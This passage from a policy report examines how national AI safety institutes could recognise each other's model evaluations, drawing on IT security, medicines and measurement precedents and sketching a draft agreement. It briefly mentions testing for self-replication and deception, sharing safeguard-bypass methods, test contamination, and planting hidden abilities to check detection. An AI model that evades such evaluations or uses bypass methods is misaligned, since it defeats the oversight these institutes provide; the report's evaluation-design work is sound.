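Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they lowered the general limit to level 2. They can still recognise higher levels if the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements, with testing instructions, that members and industry have agreed for one type of product. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a guide from the German certification body BSI, a certificate above the limit counts abroad only up to the limit. A German level 4 certificate for a product without such a profile therefore counts as level 2 in Canada.

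Members made this change because they wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce. At the higher levels, much depends on the judgement of individual evaluators, so two good laboratories may reach different conclusions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to share AI evaluations, because the most searching tests were the hardest to recognise.

Certificates also expire. Since June 2019, the organisation has archived them five years after issue unless the certifier extends them. An unchanged firewall may become less secure as attackers find new methods.

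A member may refuse to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with its laws. In particular, it may refuse one for a product that will protect classified information, but only for that use. For example, Japan could accept a German certificate for a firewall in a tax office and reject the same certificate for the defence ministry. A similar national security exception could cover much of what AI safety institutes do.

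The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The Swedish certification body, CSEC, has procedures for running the two schemes side by side, which draw on a document that the arrangement's members issued in March 2025.

### Medicines factories

A medicines factory has to follow good manufacturing practice, which covers things like the quality of its ingredients, the reliability of its laboratories and how it investigates faults. American and European inspectors used to visit some of the same factories in the same year, even ones with excellent records. In May 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement to avoid this, among other things. (Article 39 of the EU's AI Act also depends on an agreement between the EU and the other country.)

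The agreement set a three-year transition from December 1998. During that time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would assess the inspection systems of the 15 countries then in the EU, and the Europeans would assess the FDA. Afterwards, each side would normally endorse the other's inspection reports.

*Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that by August 1999 the FDA had a plan but had not decided how to apply the criteria for judging whether a European system was equivalent to its own. The FDA expected to need about $10 million, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff. After several joint inspections, it proposed to recognise only some of the EU's members. The EU refused, according to the trade article *End of TTIP?*, and the agreement on inspections never took full effect.

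The transition had achieved little when it ended in November 2001. *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004), a European Commission status table, notes that officials had repeatedly asked the FDA for a programme to evaluate the member states, most recently in March 2003. By then the EU had working agreements with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, and one with Japan began operating in May 2004. The Swiss agreement had no trial period. The Canadian one took just over four years to become operational, although the two sides had expected it to take 18 months.

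Two later changes made the American agreement easier to carry out. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its existing audits of members' authorities, in which European auditors watched national inspectors inspect a factory.

These audits use 78 indicators. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) explains that the FDA then assessed each authority itself, reviewing materials such as sample inspection reports, training records, lists of factories and conflict-of-interest rules. The European side audited the FDA, compared the two sets of legal requirements, and accepted the FDA as equivalent in the summer of 2017.

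A revised text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), also dealt with the disagreement over which countries to include. The FDA would recognise national authorities one at a time, but it had to assess all of them. Recognition could not begin until the FDA had finished at least eight assessments. If it did not finish the rest by July 15, 2019, the arrangement would end, although late paperwork from a European authority could extend the deadline.

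The FDA recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019, four days before the deadline and 21 years after the original signing. The threat of losing the whole arrangement probably helped, because the 1998 transition carried no such threat and both sides let it run out.

The FDA can recognise a foreign authority for only some kinds of factory. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, its recognition of Malta's authority excludes sterile medicines, and its recognition of Slovakia's covers only factories that make certain active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. Limiting recognition in this way allowed the FDA to recognise a small authority for the work it did well.

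Under the 2017 text, accepting a report means relying "on the factual findings" in it. If French inspectors find contaminated equipment, the FDA normally accepts that finding but decides for itself whether to act against the manufacturer. The treaty's name is a little misleading by the World Health Organization's definitions. The WHO would call this "reliance" and uses "recognition" only for adopting another authority's decision as one's own, as the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) explains.

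Either side may reject a report if it has specific reasons for concern, such as inconsistencies in the report or defects in the medicine. It must explain its decision, and it can question the inspectors through their authority. It may also suspend recognition of an authority altogether, or send its own inspectors to a factory at any time. Under the agreement, such visits are exceptions, and the local authority has a right to join them. These safeguards probably made it easier for both sides to sign, since neither had to give up the power to check the other's work.

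An inspection report may contain commercial secrets, but a foreign regulator cannot judge its conclusion without seeing the evidence. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, found that full recognition is possible only if the reports are complete and essentially unredacted. The EU and the FDA signed a confidentiality arrangement in August 2017 so that they could share such reports. Sharing seems to be harder in a wider group. According to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, regulators in a separate programme for factories that make active ingredients readily shared their inspection plans but had made only moderate progress on sharing reports, and joint inspections had fallen by half.

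*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), written for the FDA, reports that the agency put off 157 inspections in the EU in the first two years after recognition began because it had European reports. European authorities carried out another 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA did 14 for them. These numbers show that the system saves work, but not whether European inspectors missed problems that the FDA would have caught. Abdoo agreed that better data were needed.

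The system has continued to grow. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) explains that the FDA finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines on May 29, 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India. The system still excludes vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The two sides postponed a decision on them during the COVID-19 pandemic and have yet to agree a new date, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*.

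The FDA also limits its recognition to routine inspections of factories whose products are already on the market. For a new medicine, it can use a European report to help decide whether to inspect, but it does not simply accept a European inspection in place of its own. An AI safety institute often faces this harder case, because its most important work may be on an unreleased model.

Many countries could not negotiate an agreement like this one. The National Academies cite an estimate that about 100 of the World Health Organization's 194 member states lack an authority that can meet the basic requirements of medicines regulation. They suggest that such countries consider accepting the decisions of a trusted foreign authority without asking for anything in return.

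### Measurement

Most industrial countries have a national laboratory that maintains their measurement standards. It calibrates instruments for other laboratories, which in turn calibrate scales and gauges for factories. If a Japanese company makes engine parts for a French one, the French buyer needs to know that a millimetre measured in Japan is the same as one measured in France.

In October 1999, the directors of national laboratories from 38 countries, along with two international organisations, signed a mutual recognition arrangement named after the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states, 39 associates and four international organisations, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from the Japanese national laboratory AIST.

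The laboratories test one another by measuring the same object. A metal weight might travel from Tokyo to Paris to Ottawa, and each laboratory would report its result and uncertainty before seeing the others'. The organisers use the results to calculate a reference value, then publish each laboratory's difference from that value and the uncertainty of the difference. This pair of numbers is called the degree of equivalence.

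In an invented example, the reference value for a weight is 10 micrograms above one kilogram, and its own uncertainty is small enough to ignore. One laboratory measures 25 micrograms above a kilogram and another measures 40 below. Their uncertainties, at the 95% level, are 20 and 30 micrograms:

| | Difference from the reference value | Uncertainty | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 25 − 10 = +15 | 20 | Yes |
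| Second laboratory | −40 − 10 = −50 | 30 | No |

The two laboratories' results also differ from each other by 65 micrograms. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is √(20² + 30²), or about 36 micrograms, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second laboratory has probably made a mistake or overestimated its accuracy.

A laboratory with a discrepant result can look for the mistake and correct it. If the discrepancy remains, the laboratory must either state a larger uncertainty for the services concerned or withdraw them from the arrangement's public list. This is sensible because a weaker laboratory can stay in the system by claiming less, and a difference of 50 micrograms may not matter to some customers, such as those who weigh potatoes.

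Laboratories cannot compare everything they measure in this way, so each also submits a list of its services and the accuracy it claims for each. Experts from other laboratories review these claims and the quality system behind them. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 approved entries. According to an account published by the OECD, the arrangement had been growing continuously, and a review led to reforms that were largely complete by the end of 2018. Anyone can search the results in a database run by the BIPM, the international measurement bureau.

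The arrangement is not a treaty, and a regulator can reject a foreign certificate it distrusts. But the regulator can look up how the laboratory performed against its peers. SACEM cannot do this for PRS, and CISAC's yearly check includes no such comparison. PRS and GEMA could provide one by both processing the same month of radio recordings and publishing how many French songs each found.

According to AIST, the arrangement took full effect in January 2005, a little over five years after it was signed. This was quick compared with the medicines agreement, but countries had been cooperating on measurement since the Metre Convention of 1875, and their scientists were used to comparing results.

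### How the collecting societies compare

The societies have no agreed method for counting songs in bars, and foreign experts don't have to observe a society's work before another society relies on it. SACEM also cannot reject one doubtful count while keeping the rest of its agreement with PRS, whereas the FDA could reject a single inspection report.

| System | What members accept | How they check competence | When they may refuse | How long trust took |
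|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical safety data | Test data | National inspections, which foreign experts evaluate | The test did not follow the agreed rules | Eight years from the first agreement to a framework for recognising inspections |
| IT security | Certificates, up to a limit | Foreign experts follow a real case, then return periodically | Conflict with national law, especially on classified information | In place by 2000, but members narrowed it in 2014 |
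| Medicines factories | Inspectors' factual findings | Each side assesses the other's authorities | Specific concerns about a report or product | 21 years |
| Measurement | Calibration certificates | Published comparisons and expert review | Regulators remain free to decide | Five years, after more than a century of cooperation |
| Collecting societies | Authority to license, along with counts and payments | CISAC's yearly check of documents and occasional reviews | No right to reject a single count, but a society can end the contract | No set trial period |

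## Does the comparison with collecting societies hold for AI evaluation?

Collecting societies have relied on each other for about a century, with weaker checks than governments use for medicines or measurement. If this works for songs, it might also work for AI evaluations. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Collecting societies and AI safety institutes are both national bodies with authority only at home.
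2. Songs and AI models both cross borders.
3. Partners who depend on each other have a reason to do honest work.
4. People can find mistakes and correct them.
5. Repeating the same work in every country is wasteful.

The premises about national bodies and borders are broadly true. The other three are weaker for AI than for music, which affects how much testing each country should repeat.

### National bodies, global models

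SACEM needs PRS to collect royalties from bars and radio stations in Britain. Testing an AI model doesn't depend on location in this way. If a developer gives the Canadian institute access to a model, the institute's staff can run a hacking test in Ottawa just as British staff can in London. But Canada may lack the access, the money or the experts.

A partner's work is easier to check in AI evaluation than in music licensing, because an evaluation can be repeated. If the Canadian institute doubts a British result and has access to the model, it can repeat twenty of the tasks and compare the answers. SACEM, the French collecting society, cannot go back and count the songs that British bars played last year.

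Besides foreign governments, a country can turn to independent evaluators for help. In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank, Marta Granados Hernández mentions two: METR in Berkeley, which tests whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Kenya could hire one of them without an agreement between institutes, provided it had the money and the developer cooperated.

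Political control is a more awkward difference. A collecting society answers mainly to its members, who want their money from abroad, while an AI safety institute answers to a government that may have other priorities. Stan reports that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute. Even if the two institutes' staff work well together, a decision made elsewhere in government can force them to stop.

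AI models, and the harm they can do, cross borders at least as easily as songs. The Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the most advanced models as crossing borders in their "development, deployment and impact". A mistake by PRS in counting a French song harms nobody in Japan, but if the British institute misses a model's ability to attack power stations, someone could use that model against Japan, even if Japan never relied on the British test.

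However, unlike a song, which is the same everywhere, a model may be less safe in one country than in another. Komaitis argues that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. A British finding on hacking should apply in Kenya with little change, but a finding that the model refuses to write fraudulent messages is much weaker evidence that it would refuse to write them in Kiswahili.

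### Do partners keep each other honest?

If PRS cheats, SACEM can threaten to end their agreement, which would cost British composers their French income. An AI evaluation institute can only threaten to withhold its reports, tools or staff time. This might work between Britain and the United States, since each produces tests that the other wants. It would work less well for Kenya, because Britain could probably manage without Kenyan reports.

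Payments between collecting societies can also be very one-sided, but even a small society controls the licence fees in its own country, which a large society wants. Kenyans' use of ChatGPT doesn't give Kenya's institute anything comparable to offer. The leading developers are in a few countries, and if their own governments allow it, they decide which foreign institutes see a new model early.

When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that could examine its safety, according to CEPA. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency began testing a later model, Mythos 5, after Brussels negotiated for access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports a three-month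 delay. If a market as large as the EU has to wait that long, a smaller country can expect to wait longer.

Joint testing does not remove this inequality. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the Network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests too, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

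In the third exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The lead institute ran these tasks and scored them with its own tools. Canada translated material, graded responses and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Canada is rich, so poverty alone does not explain this division of work. Adan and colleagues note that the published records don't show whether either institute wanted a different role.

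A study of twelve African evaluation projects found that African researchers were never more than partly independent when they designed a test but depended on others for computing power or access to models. This finding follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It is still a useful warning that an institute can contribute a great deal to a joint test and be unable to check the result.

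Countries can exchange different things. The Cabinet Office, for example, describes the partnership between Britain and Canada as combining Canadian strength in AI research with British expertise in testing. Such an exchange can benefit both sides, but it is hard to tell when one has stopped doing its share. PRS and SACEM can compare pounds with euros, but there is no common unit for comparing a set of Kiswahili fraud tasks with a confidential report on biological weapons.

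Some of the most useful information may never be exchanged. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the British and American institutes share their evaluation standards and testing software with the whole Network, and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods or the results for models already on the market. By default, they would withhold results for unreleased models from the Network, because a leak could help competitors and damage developers' trust. This is sensible advice for the two institutes, but the other members would learn about a danger only after the model's release.

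AI institutes may need less discipline than collecting societies do. PRS can keep more money for its own members by undercounting French songs, but the British institute gains nothing by overlooking a model's hacking ability, because its own government relies on the same result. Canada therefore benefits from the British institute's care without having to make threats.

This protection is weaker when the result matters mainly abroad, as with safeguards in Kiswahili. It also fails if a government wants to protect a domestic company or embarrass a foreign one. In those cases Canada would need another reason to trust the result, and threatening to withhold its own reports might not be enough.

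The events of September 2026 are weak evidence that mutual dependence keeps partners cooperating. The White House interrupted Britain's access even though both countries benefited from their partnership. It soon reversed the decision, but The Straits Times presents this as a softer American stance on international safety work and does not mention any British threat to retaliate.

### Can anyone undo a mistake?

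If PRS pays the wrong society £280, it can deduct the money from a later payment and send it to the right one. Money could in principle repair even the damage done by the scheme at SGAE, which may have diverted millions of euros.

A mistake in an AI evaluation may be as easy to correct as one made by a collecting society. If an institute reports the wrong score on a school maths test, it can publish a correction and probably nobody will have suffered. But if it misses a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, a correction may come too late.

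How much anyone can still do after a mistake depends partly on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards or switch it off, though switching it off cannot undo an attack that has already happened. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration promised to have ways of shutting down operations "within their control". Once a company has published a model's weights, however, copies may be running on thousands of computers that it doesn't control. Testers of Kimi K3 had only days to find a mistake before its weights were due to be published.

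Finding a problem before release is therefore much more useful than finding it afterwards. CEPA reports that the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model. Granados Hernández holds a Google public policy fellowship, and Google is one of the companies that give the institute early access. Still, the example shows that an extra test before release can lead to weaknesses being fixed in time.

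The institute usually does less harm by wrongly reporting a danger than by missing a real one. After a false report, the developer may lose money by delaying the release, and the public may wait a few months for a useful product, but another test can end the delay.

### Would anyone notice?

Collecting societies rely heavily on complaints. A French composer may not know how often British stations played her song, but she may hear from friends that it was on the radio and ask why no money has arrived.

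It is less obvious who would complain about a mistake in an AI evaluation. If the British institute wrongly reports that a model can help make a biological weapon, the developer will object at once and produce its own test results. But if the institute wrongly reports that the model can't, the developer has no reason to object and may not know about the mistake. The people it could harm have probably never heard of the test.

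Complaints will therefore correct errors that overstate a model's risk more often than errors that understate it. An institute that acts on developers' complaints could gradually become too lenient, even if every complaint it accepts is justified.

Reassuring findings are also harder to confirm because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, an evaluation cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Outside researchers may later find an ability that an institute missed, or one of the model's millions of users may discover it by accident. But criminals may find it too, and they are unlikely to report it.

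Sometimes people who could recognise a grading mistake have little control over the test. In the 2025 agent exercise, the automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya had to use grading tools designed by others. Without human graders to check these tools, the tools' errors could have gone into the final score.

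Confidentiality also makes mistakes harder to find, because far fewer people can check a model's answers about biological weapons than can check who wrote a song.

### When is a second test worth its cost?

Developers have good reason to resist repeated testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they will not want to wait through many rounds of evaluations that produce the same evidence. But a second test may find something that the first one missed. A simple rule compares this benefit with the cost. A second test is worth doing if:

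cost < d × q × (1 − r) × L

- d is the chance that the model has a particular danger.
- q is the chance that the first test misses the danger if it exists.
- r is the chance that the second test also misses it, given that the first one did.
- L is the loss if nobody finds the danger.

In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the first test would miss it one time in five. The loss would be £1,000 million, and a second test would cost £5 million. The value of the second test then depends on how likely it is to repeat the first one's mistake:

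| Second test | Calculation (£ million) | Value | Worth £5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely repeats the first test's mistake (r = 0.2) | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 | 8 | Yes |
| Usually repeats it (r = 0.8) | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 | 2 | No |
| Rarely repeats it, but the loss is only £50 million | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 | 0.4 | No |

If a missed danger would cause a loss of £1,000 million, the second test pays for itself only by catching more than half of the dangers the first one missed. If the loss would be £50 million, the test would not pay for itself even if it caught all of them. This is a good reason to accept a foreign evaluation when a mistake would do little harm.

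The rule also suggests that ten institutes rarely need to run the same test. Suppose a third institute would also catch 80% of what the first two missed. With the larger loss, its test would be worth only £1.6 million, because two good tests would already have found most dangers. Two institutes could run the test and the other eight could accept their results.

Somebody still has to pay for the second test. If the £1,000 million loss fell equally on ten countries, each would lose £100 million. The test would be worth £8 million to the ten together but only £0.8 million to each, so a government that considered only its own loss would refuse to pay £5 million for it. Unless the countries share the cost, they may all wait for someone else to run the test.

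Nobody knows the true values of d, q and r for a new model. r is particularly hard to estimate, because a danger that both tests missed leaves no record. Institutes could estimate it roughly by training a harmless, hidden ability into a model and asking two teams to find it. The rule also assumes that someone acts on a warning in time, and it ignores the problems that false alarms cause.

For the worst dangers, though, rough numbers may be enough. If the loss were £100 billion, even a second test that usually repeated the first one's mistake would be worth £200 million. A more independent test would be worth £800 million, so it would still be the better choice at a similar price.

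### The drawback of shared methods

When institutes use the same tasks, software and graders, they can accept each other's results more easily, but they also make the same mistakes. Shared methods increase r in the rule, so a second test is less likely to find anything new.

Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture" in which every institute depends on the same ideas. A strategy may also be harder to change once several institutes have adopted it. She would presumably want at least one team to try something else, as would any Canadian official worried about a missed danger.

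Using identical tasks, prompts and graders gives two tests the same blind spots. The institutes can standardise how they keep logs, record the model version and report uncertainty without much risk, because this does not create shared blind spots.

The right method for a second test depends on its purpose. If Canada wants to know whether the British institute works carefully, it should repeat some of the institute's tasks, because any difference in the results will be easy to investigate. If it wants to find dangers that Britain missed, it should use different tasks and perhaps a different kind of test. A matching score on repeated tasks is good evidence that the British staff followed their method, but weak evidence that the method was good.

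### Could the institutes divide the work?

Institutes could reduce repetition by specialising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that one could study how models work internally while another tested whether they help people acquire biological skills. Developers would face fewer similar requests, and each institute could build more expertise in its field.

In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement for Britain and the EU. The British institute might lead research into new methods and the most advanced abilities, while the EU AI Office worked on standardising evaluations and fitting them into regulation. They list mutual recognition of results as one possibility. They warn that specialisation works badly if one side's results are useful only in its own jurisdiction, or if its political priorities have influenced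 the work.

Relying on a single specialist carries a further risk. If Britain had been the only Network member testing new American models for hacking skills in September 2026, the White House's request would have left all ten members without a new result. An institute that stops testing in some field may also lose the people who can judge foreign reports in that field. Komaitis accepts that not every country needs a laboratory for the most advanced models, but argues that a government cannot make informed decisions if it relies entirely on assessments produced elsewhere.

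Some independent checks take little extra work. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes could each interpret the same results separately where the methods are uncertain. For example, British testers could run a model once and give the transcripts to Canadian and Japanese experts, who would judge them without seeing the British conclusions. This could reveal a lenient grader or a finding that goes beyond the evidence, and the developer would need to provide the model only once.

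Reviewing the British testers' transcripts would not reveal an ability that their tests never brought out. For the most serious dangers, at least one other institute would still need access to the model and the freedom to test it with its own methods.

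## What would a recognition agreement between institutes contain?

An institute that wants to rely on some foreign tests and repeat others needs rules for deciding which to repeat. No public agreement between AI safety institutes contains such rules, but researchers and the institutes have suggested parts of an agreement that would.

### Who has proposed recognition?

The Oxford policy brief on Britain and the EU, *Looking Ahead*, comes closest to describing a recognition agreement. Thurnherr and colleagues set out four ways for the two institutes to deal with each other: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. They place mutual recognition of results under collaboration, the closest of the four, and suggest a memorandum of understanding as a first step towards making results usable in both places. But they recommend collaboration mainly for work that involves little sensitive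 information. They would keep separate any tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model, so mutual recognition would leave out many of the tests a partner cannot easily repeat.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that the Network's members decide which kinds of information to share. It also proposes tiers of membership, with established institutes at the core. Recognition would be easier to start in a small core group, but countries outside the group might have to accept its results without any say in how it runs its tests.

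Another approach is to certify countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international organisation that would set standards and might monitor whether governments follow them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Kenya could then accept results from any country that passed, without inspecting each institute. However, a country with good rules may still have testers who do not know how to bring out a model's best performance.

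*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that scores countries partly on mutual recognition of certification, has the same weakness. One criterion is whether a country's accreditation body, which vouches for its laboratories and certifiers, has signed an international recognition arrangement. A country can meet this criterion without ever accepting a foreign AI evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) focuses on companies, proposing that qualified outsiders check developers' claims about safety and security at defined levels of assurance. For now, it recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading developers. A foreign government could use these levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, but the levels would not oblige it to accept the result.

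*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets out an objection that applies to all these proposals. Test methods vary so much that others have trouble verifying or reproducing the results, and countries differ in what they count as sufficient proof. Test results are an important part of the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper recommends safety case templates with parts that each jurisdiction can select and adapt.

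The institutes have written more about reporting than about recognition. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute on the website of its ministry, ISED, lists what a report should contain and what testers should withhold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the Network (NAAIMES), covers the records that testers should keep.

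### A draft agreement

No government has proposed the agreement below. It combines published advice with terms from other fields. Terms marked "new" do not come from any of the AI proposals above.

| Term | Precedent elsewhere | Source for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope by type of test | The FDA recognises some authorities for certain factories only | Partly Thurnherr and colleagues, who separate sensitive tests |
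| Exact model version | Codes for songs and recordings | NAAIMES and ISED ask testers to record it; the rules for updates are new |
| Minimum evidence file | Raw data from chemical safety studies | ISED and NAAIMES |
| Confidentiality and consent | The confidentiality arrangement for medicines inspections | Thurnherr and ISED; the consent clause is new |
| Observation by the partner | Foreign experts follow a real IT security case | New |
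| Notice of errors | Collecting societies report mistaken payments | New |
| Disputes | Mediation between collecting societies | New |
| Suspension | Either side can suspend a medicines authority | New |
| Right to retest or refuse | Medicines inspections and IT security certificates | New |

### Which tests, and which model?

The agreement could begin with automated tests of what a model can do, because the Network already has guidance on these. Models with public weights are the easiest to start with, because any partner with enough computing power can download one and check another institute's results. According to NIST, the American institute has assessed several such models from China, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

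The main objection to this scope is that it leaves out the most important tests, much as the IT security arrangement narrowed to the less thorough ones. The agreement could cover more tests if it required an agreed method and evidence of serious elicitation only for reassuring findings, since a transcript that shows a model succeeding at a task is easier to accept than one that shows it failing.

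The scope can also grow as methods settle. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help people get from a model. If the institutes adopted common practices for uplift studies, they could add those studies to the agreement.

Each finding must apply to an exact version of a model. If the weights are public, the institutes can identify the version by its hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if even one number in the weights changes. An institute that can use a model only through the developer's website or software interface cannot calculate a hash, so the developer would have to supply a version number and promise in writing to change it with every update. A short behavioural test could help check that promise.

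The identifier must also cover the provider, the tools and the reasoning setting, since these can change the results. NAAIMES also asks testers to record whether the safeguards were on or off.

If a collecting society cannot tell whether a station played a song or an adaptation of it, CISAC's rules have it pay the people behind the original. This default is sensible for royalties but dangerous for AI. If Canada does not know which version of a model Canadians are using, it should not assume that the original finding still applies.

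Developers will object that they update their models too often for every change to trigger a new test. The agreement could therefore distinguish between changes:

- A new price or website design affects no findings.
- New safeguards end recognition of safeguard tests, but not of ability tests that the institute ran with the safeguards off.
- New weights or tools make all findings provisional until somebody runs a spot check.

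Findings also need an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, because people find better ways to use a model even if the model stays the same.

### What goes into the evidence file?

ISED asks testers to declare any conflicts of interest, in addition to the report contents that the Network's members have already agreed on. These conflicts usually concern the tester's relationship with the developer. In an agreement between governments, the declaration should also cover political interests, such as a government's wish to promote a domestic company.

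The file should also include the logs and settings that the Network tells testers to keep. NAAIMES also asks for logs of any automatic grader's judgements and a label on each log showing whether it comes from a trial run or the final test.

The Network's guidance also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that testers write down and approve their plan before they receive the model. If the British institute planned five tests and reported four, its Canadian partner could then ask about the fifth.

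A complete file may be far too long to read, so a partner could read a random sample and every attempt that the main finding depends on. Small institutes would also need a short summary. Testers can fill in every heading of a template without testing well, so partners would still need to use the file to check the work. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming.

### Who may see what?

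ISED distinguishes three audiences for an evaluation: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Thurnherr divides the trusted bodies further, because some information too sensitive for the whole Network may be suitable for one close ally. For each piece of information, she asks whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

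The table applies these distinctions to a British report on a model that is already on the market. The division is a suggestion, and only parts of it come directly from the two papers.

| Part of the report | Public | All Network members | Close partner | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and scores | Yes, unless they would guide an attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methods | General description | Most details | All details | Enough to understand the result |
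| Ordinary transcripts | A few examples | A sample | All | Those that show a problem |
| Hazardous details, such as answers about weapons | No | Case by case | Named experts only | What it needs to fix the problem |
| Trade secrets | No | No | Only with the developer's consent | It already has them |

The developer should not receive all the private test questions, even though it owns the model. It could train the next version on them, deliberately or by accident, and make the test useless.

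The rules would be stricter for an unreleased model, where only the developer and a trusted ally might see even the results. Thurnherr points out that a rival could learn from a leaked result which line of research to pursue. The result becomes less sensitive once the model is on sale, so the file should state when each restriction ends.

The Canadian institute is more willing to share some hazardous material. ISED says that testers could securely send methods for bypassing safeguards to government bodies such as the Network's members. But each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the risk with nine recipients would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. That seems a high risk to take with a working method of attack if only two of the nine have staff who can use it to check the finding.

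### The developer's consent

The FDA can legally share certain trade secrets with foreign regulators, but the British AI institute would need the developer's permission. It should ask before testing begins, because a company that has seen a bad result has more reason to refuse.

The consent form could name the partners, the parts of the report they may see and the staff who may read them. It should let the developer remove trade secrets but not findings. The report should state what kind of material is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusion. The developer should agree to let partners run small spot checks and to keep the tested version available for a year, in case someone needs to repeat the test.

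A company could refuse these terms, or accept them but offer less access. Thurnherr warns that developers may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely. The institute might therefore have to choose between testing a model and being able to share the results. If it chose to test, it could mark the report as unsuitable for recognition, so that partners would at least know they need another source.

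The developer's consent may not be enough, as the White House's intervention in September 2026 showed. Each institute should promise to tell its partners, as far as the law allows, if its government blocks a test or changes a report. A government that wants to hide its influence could also forbid this disclosure, so silence would not prove that a report was free of interference.

### Can a partner rely on evidence it may not see?

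CEPA observes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. But some evidence about weapons and hacking will remain secret, and an agreement that required full disclosure would exclude it.

If the British institute reports that a model gives useful advice on making a biological weapon but cannot send Canada the model's answers, Canada could send a biologist with a security clearance to read them in London. She could report whether they support the finding without bringing any of them back. This would work well for catching misjudged answers, but less well if the British testers had asked the wrong questions, unless she could also propose new ones.

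Alternatively, Canada could write a program that counts how often the model refused or how often two graders disagreed. Britain would run it on the confidential transcripts and return only the totals. Thurnherr and colleagues list privacy-preserving methods for audits as something Britain and the EU could develop together. According to NIST, the American institute has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without exposing it. Such tools protect the transcripts, but Canada could not use them to confirm that the British institute had supplied all of them.

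Canada could also write its own questions and have the British institute run them. This would check the finding with new material, although British staff would still control the model and the prompts.

If none of this is possible, how much Canada can rely on the finding depends on what it intends to do. It can reasonably act on a warning without seeing the evidence if the precaution takes little effort, such as asking the developer for more information, but it should not drop a safeguard against a serious danger solely because of a reassurance it cannot check. When it advises ministers, it should say whether its own staff tested the model, read the evidence or only received the conclusion.

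This distinction also matters when a country that has accepted a result passes it on to another. If Canada accepts a British result and Japan then accepts Canada's advice, three governments may appear to agree even though only one institute has tested the model. A common register could prevent this. *The Evaluation Differential* suggests a register where institutes record which safety claims they have audited and with what restrictions, and revise those claims after a model changes. The register should also show which institutes ran tests and which only accepted the results.

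### Checks, errors and disagreements

Before recognition begins, staff from each institute should follow one of the other's evaluations from the choice of tasks to the final report. British and Canadian staff could do this during the exchanges that, according to the Cabinet Office, the two countries are exploring. AI requires a further check because careful staff can still miss an ability. Each institute could try to find a harmless ability that its partner has hidden in a model. Both exercises take time that small institutes may not have. Because testers may also work more carefully when watched, a partner should be able to inspect an ordinary case later, at short notice.

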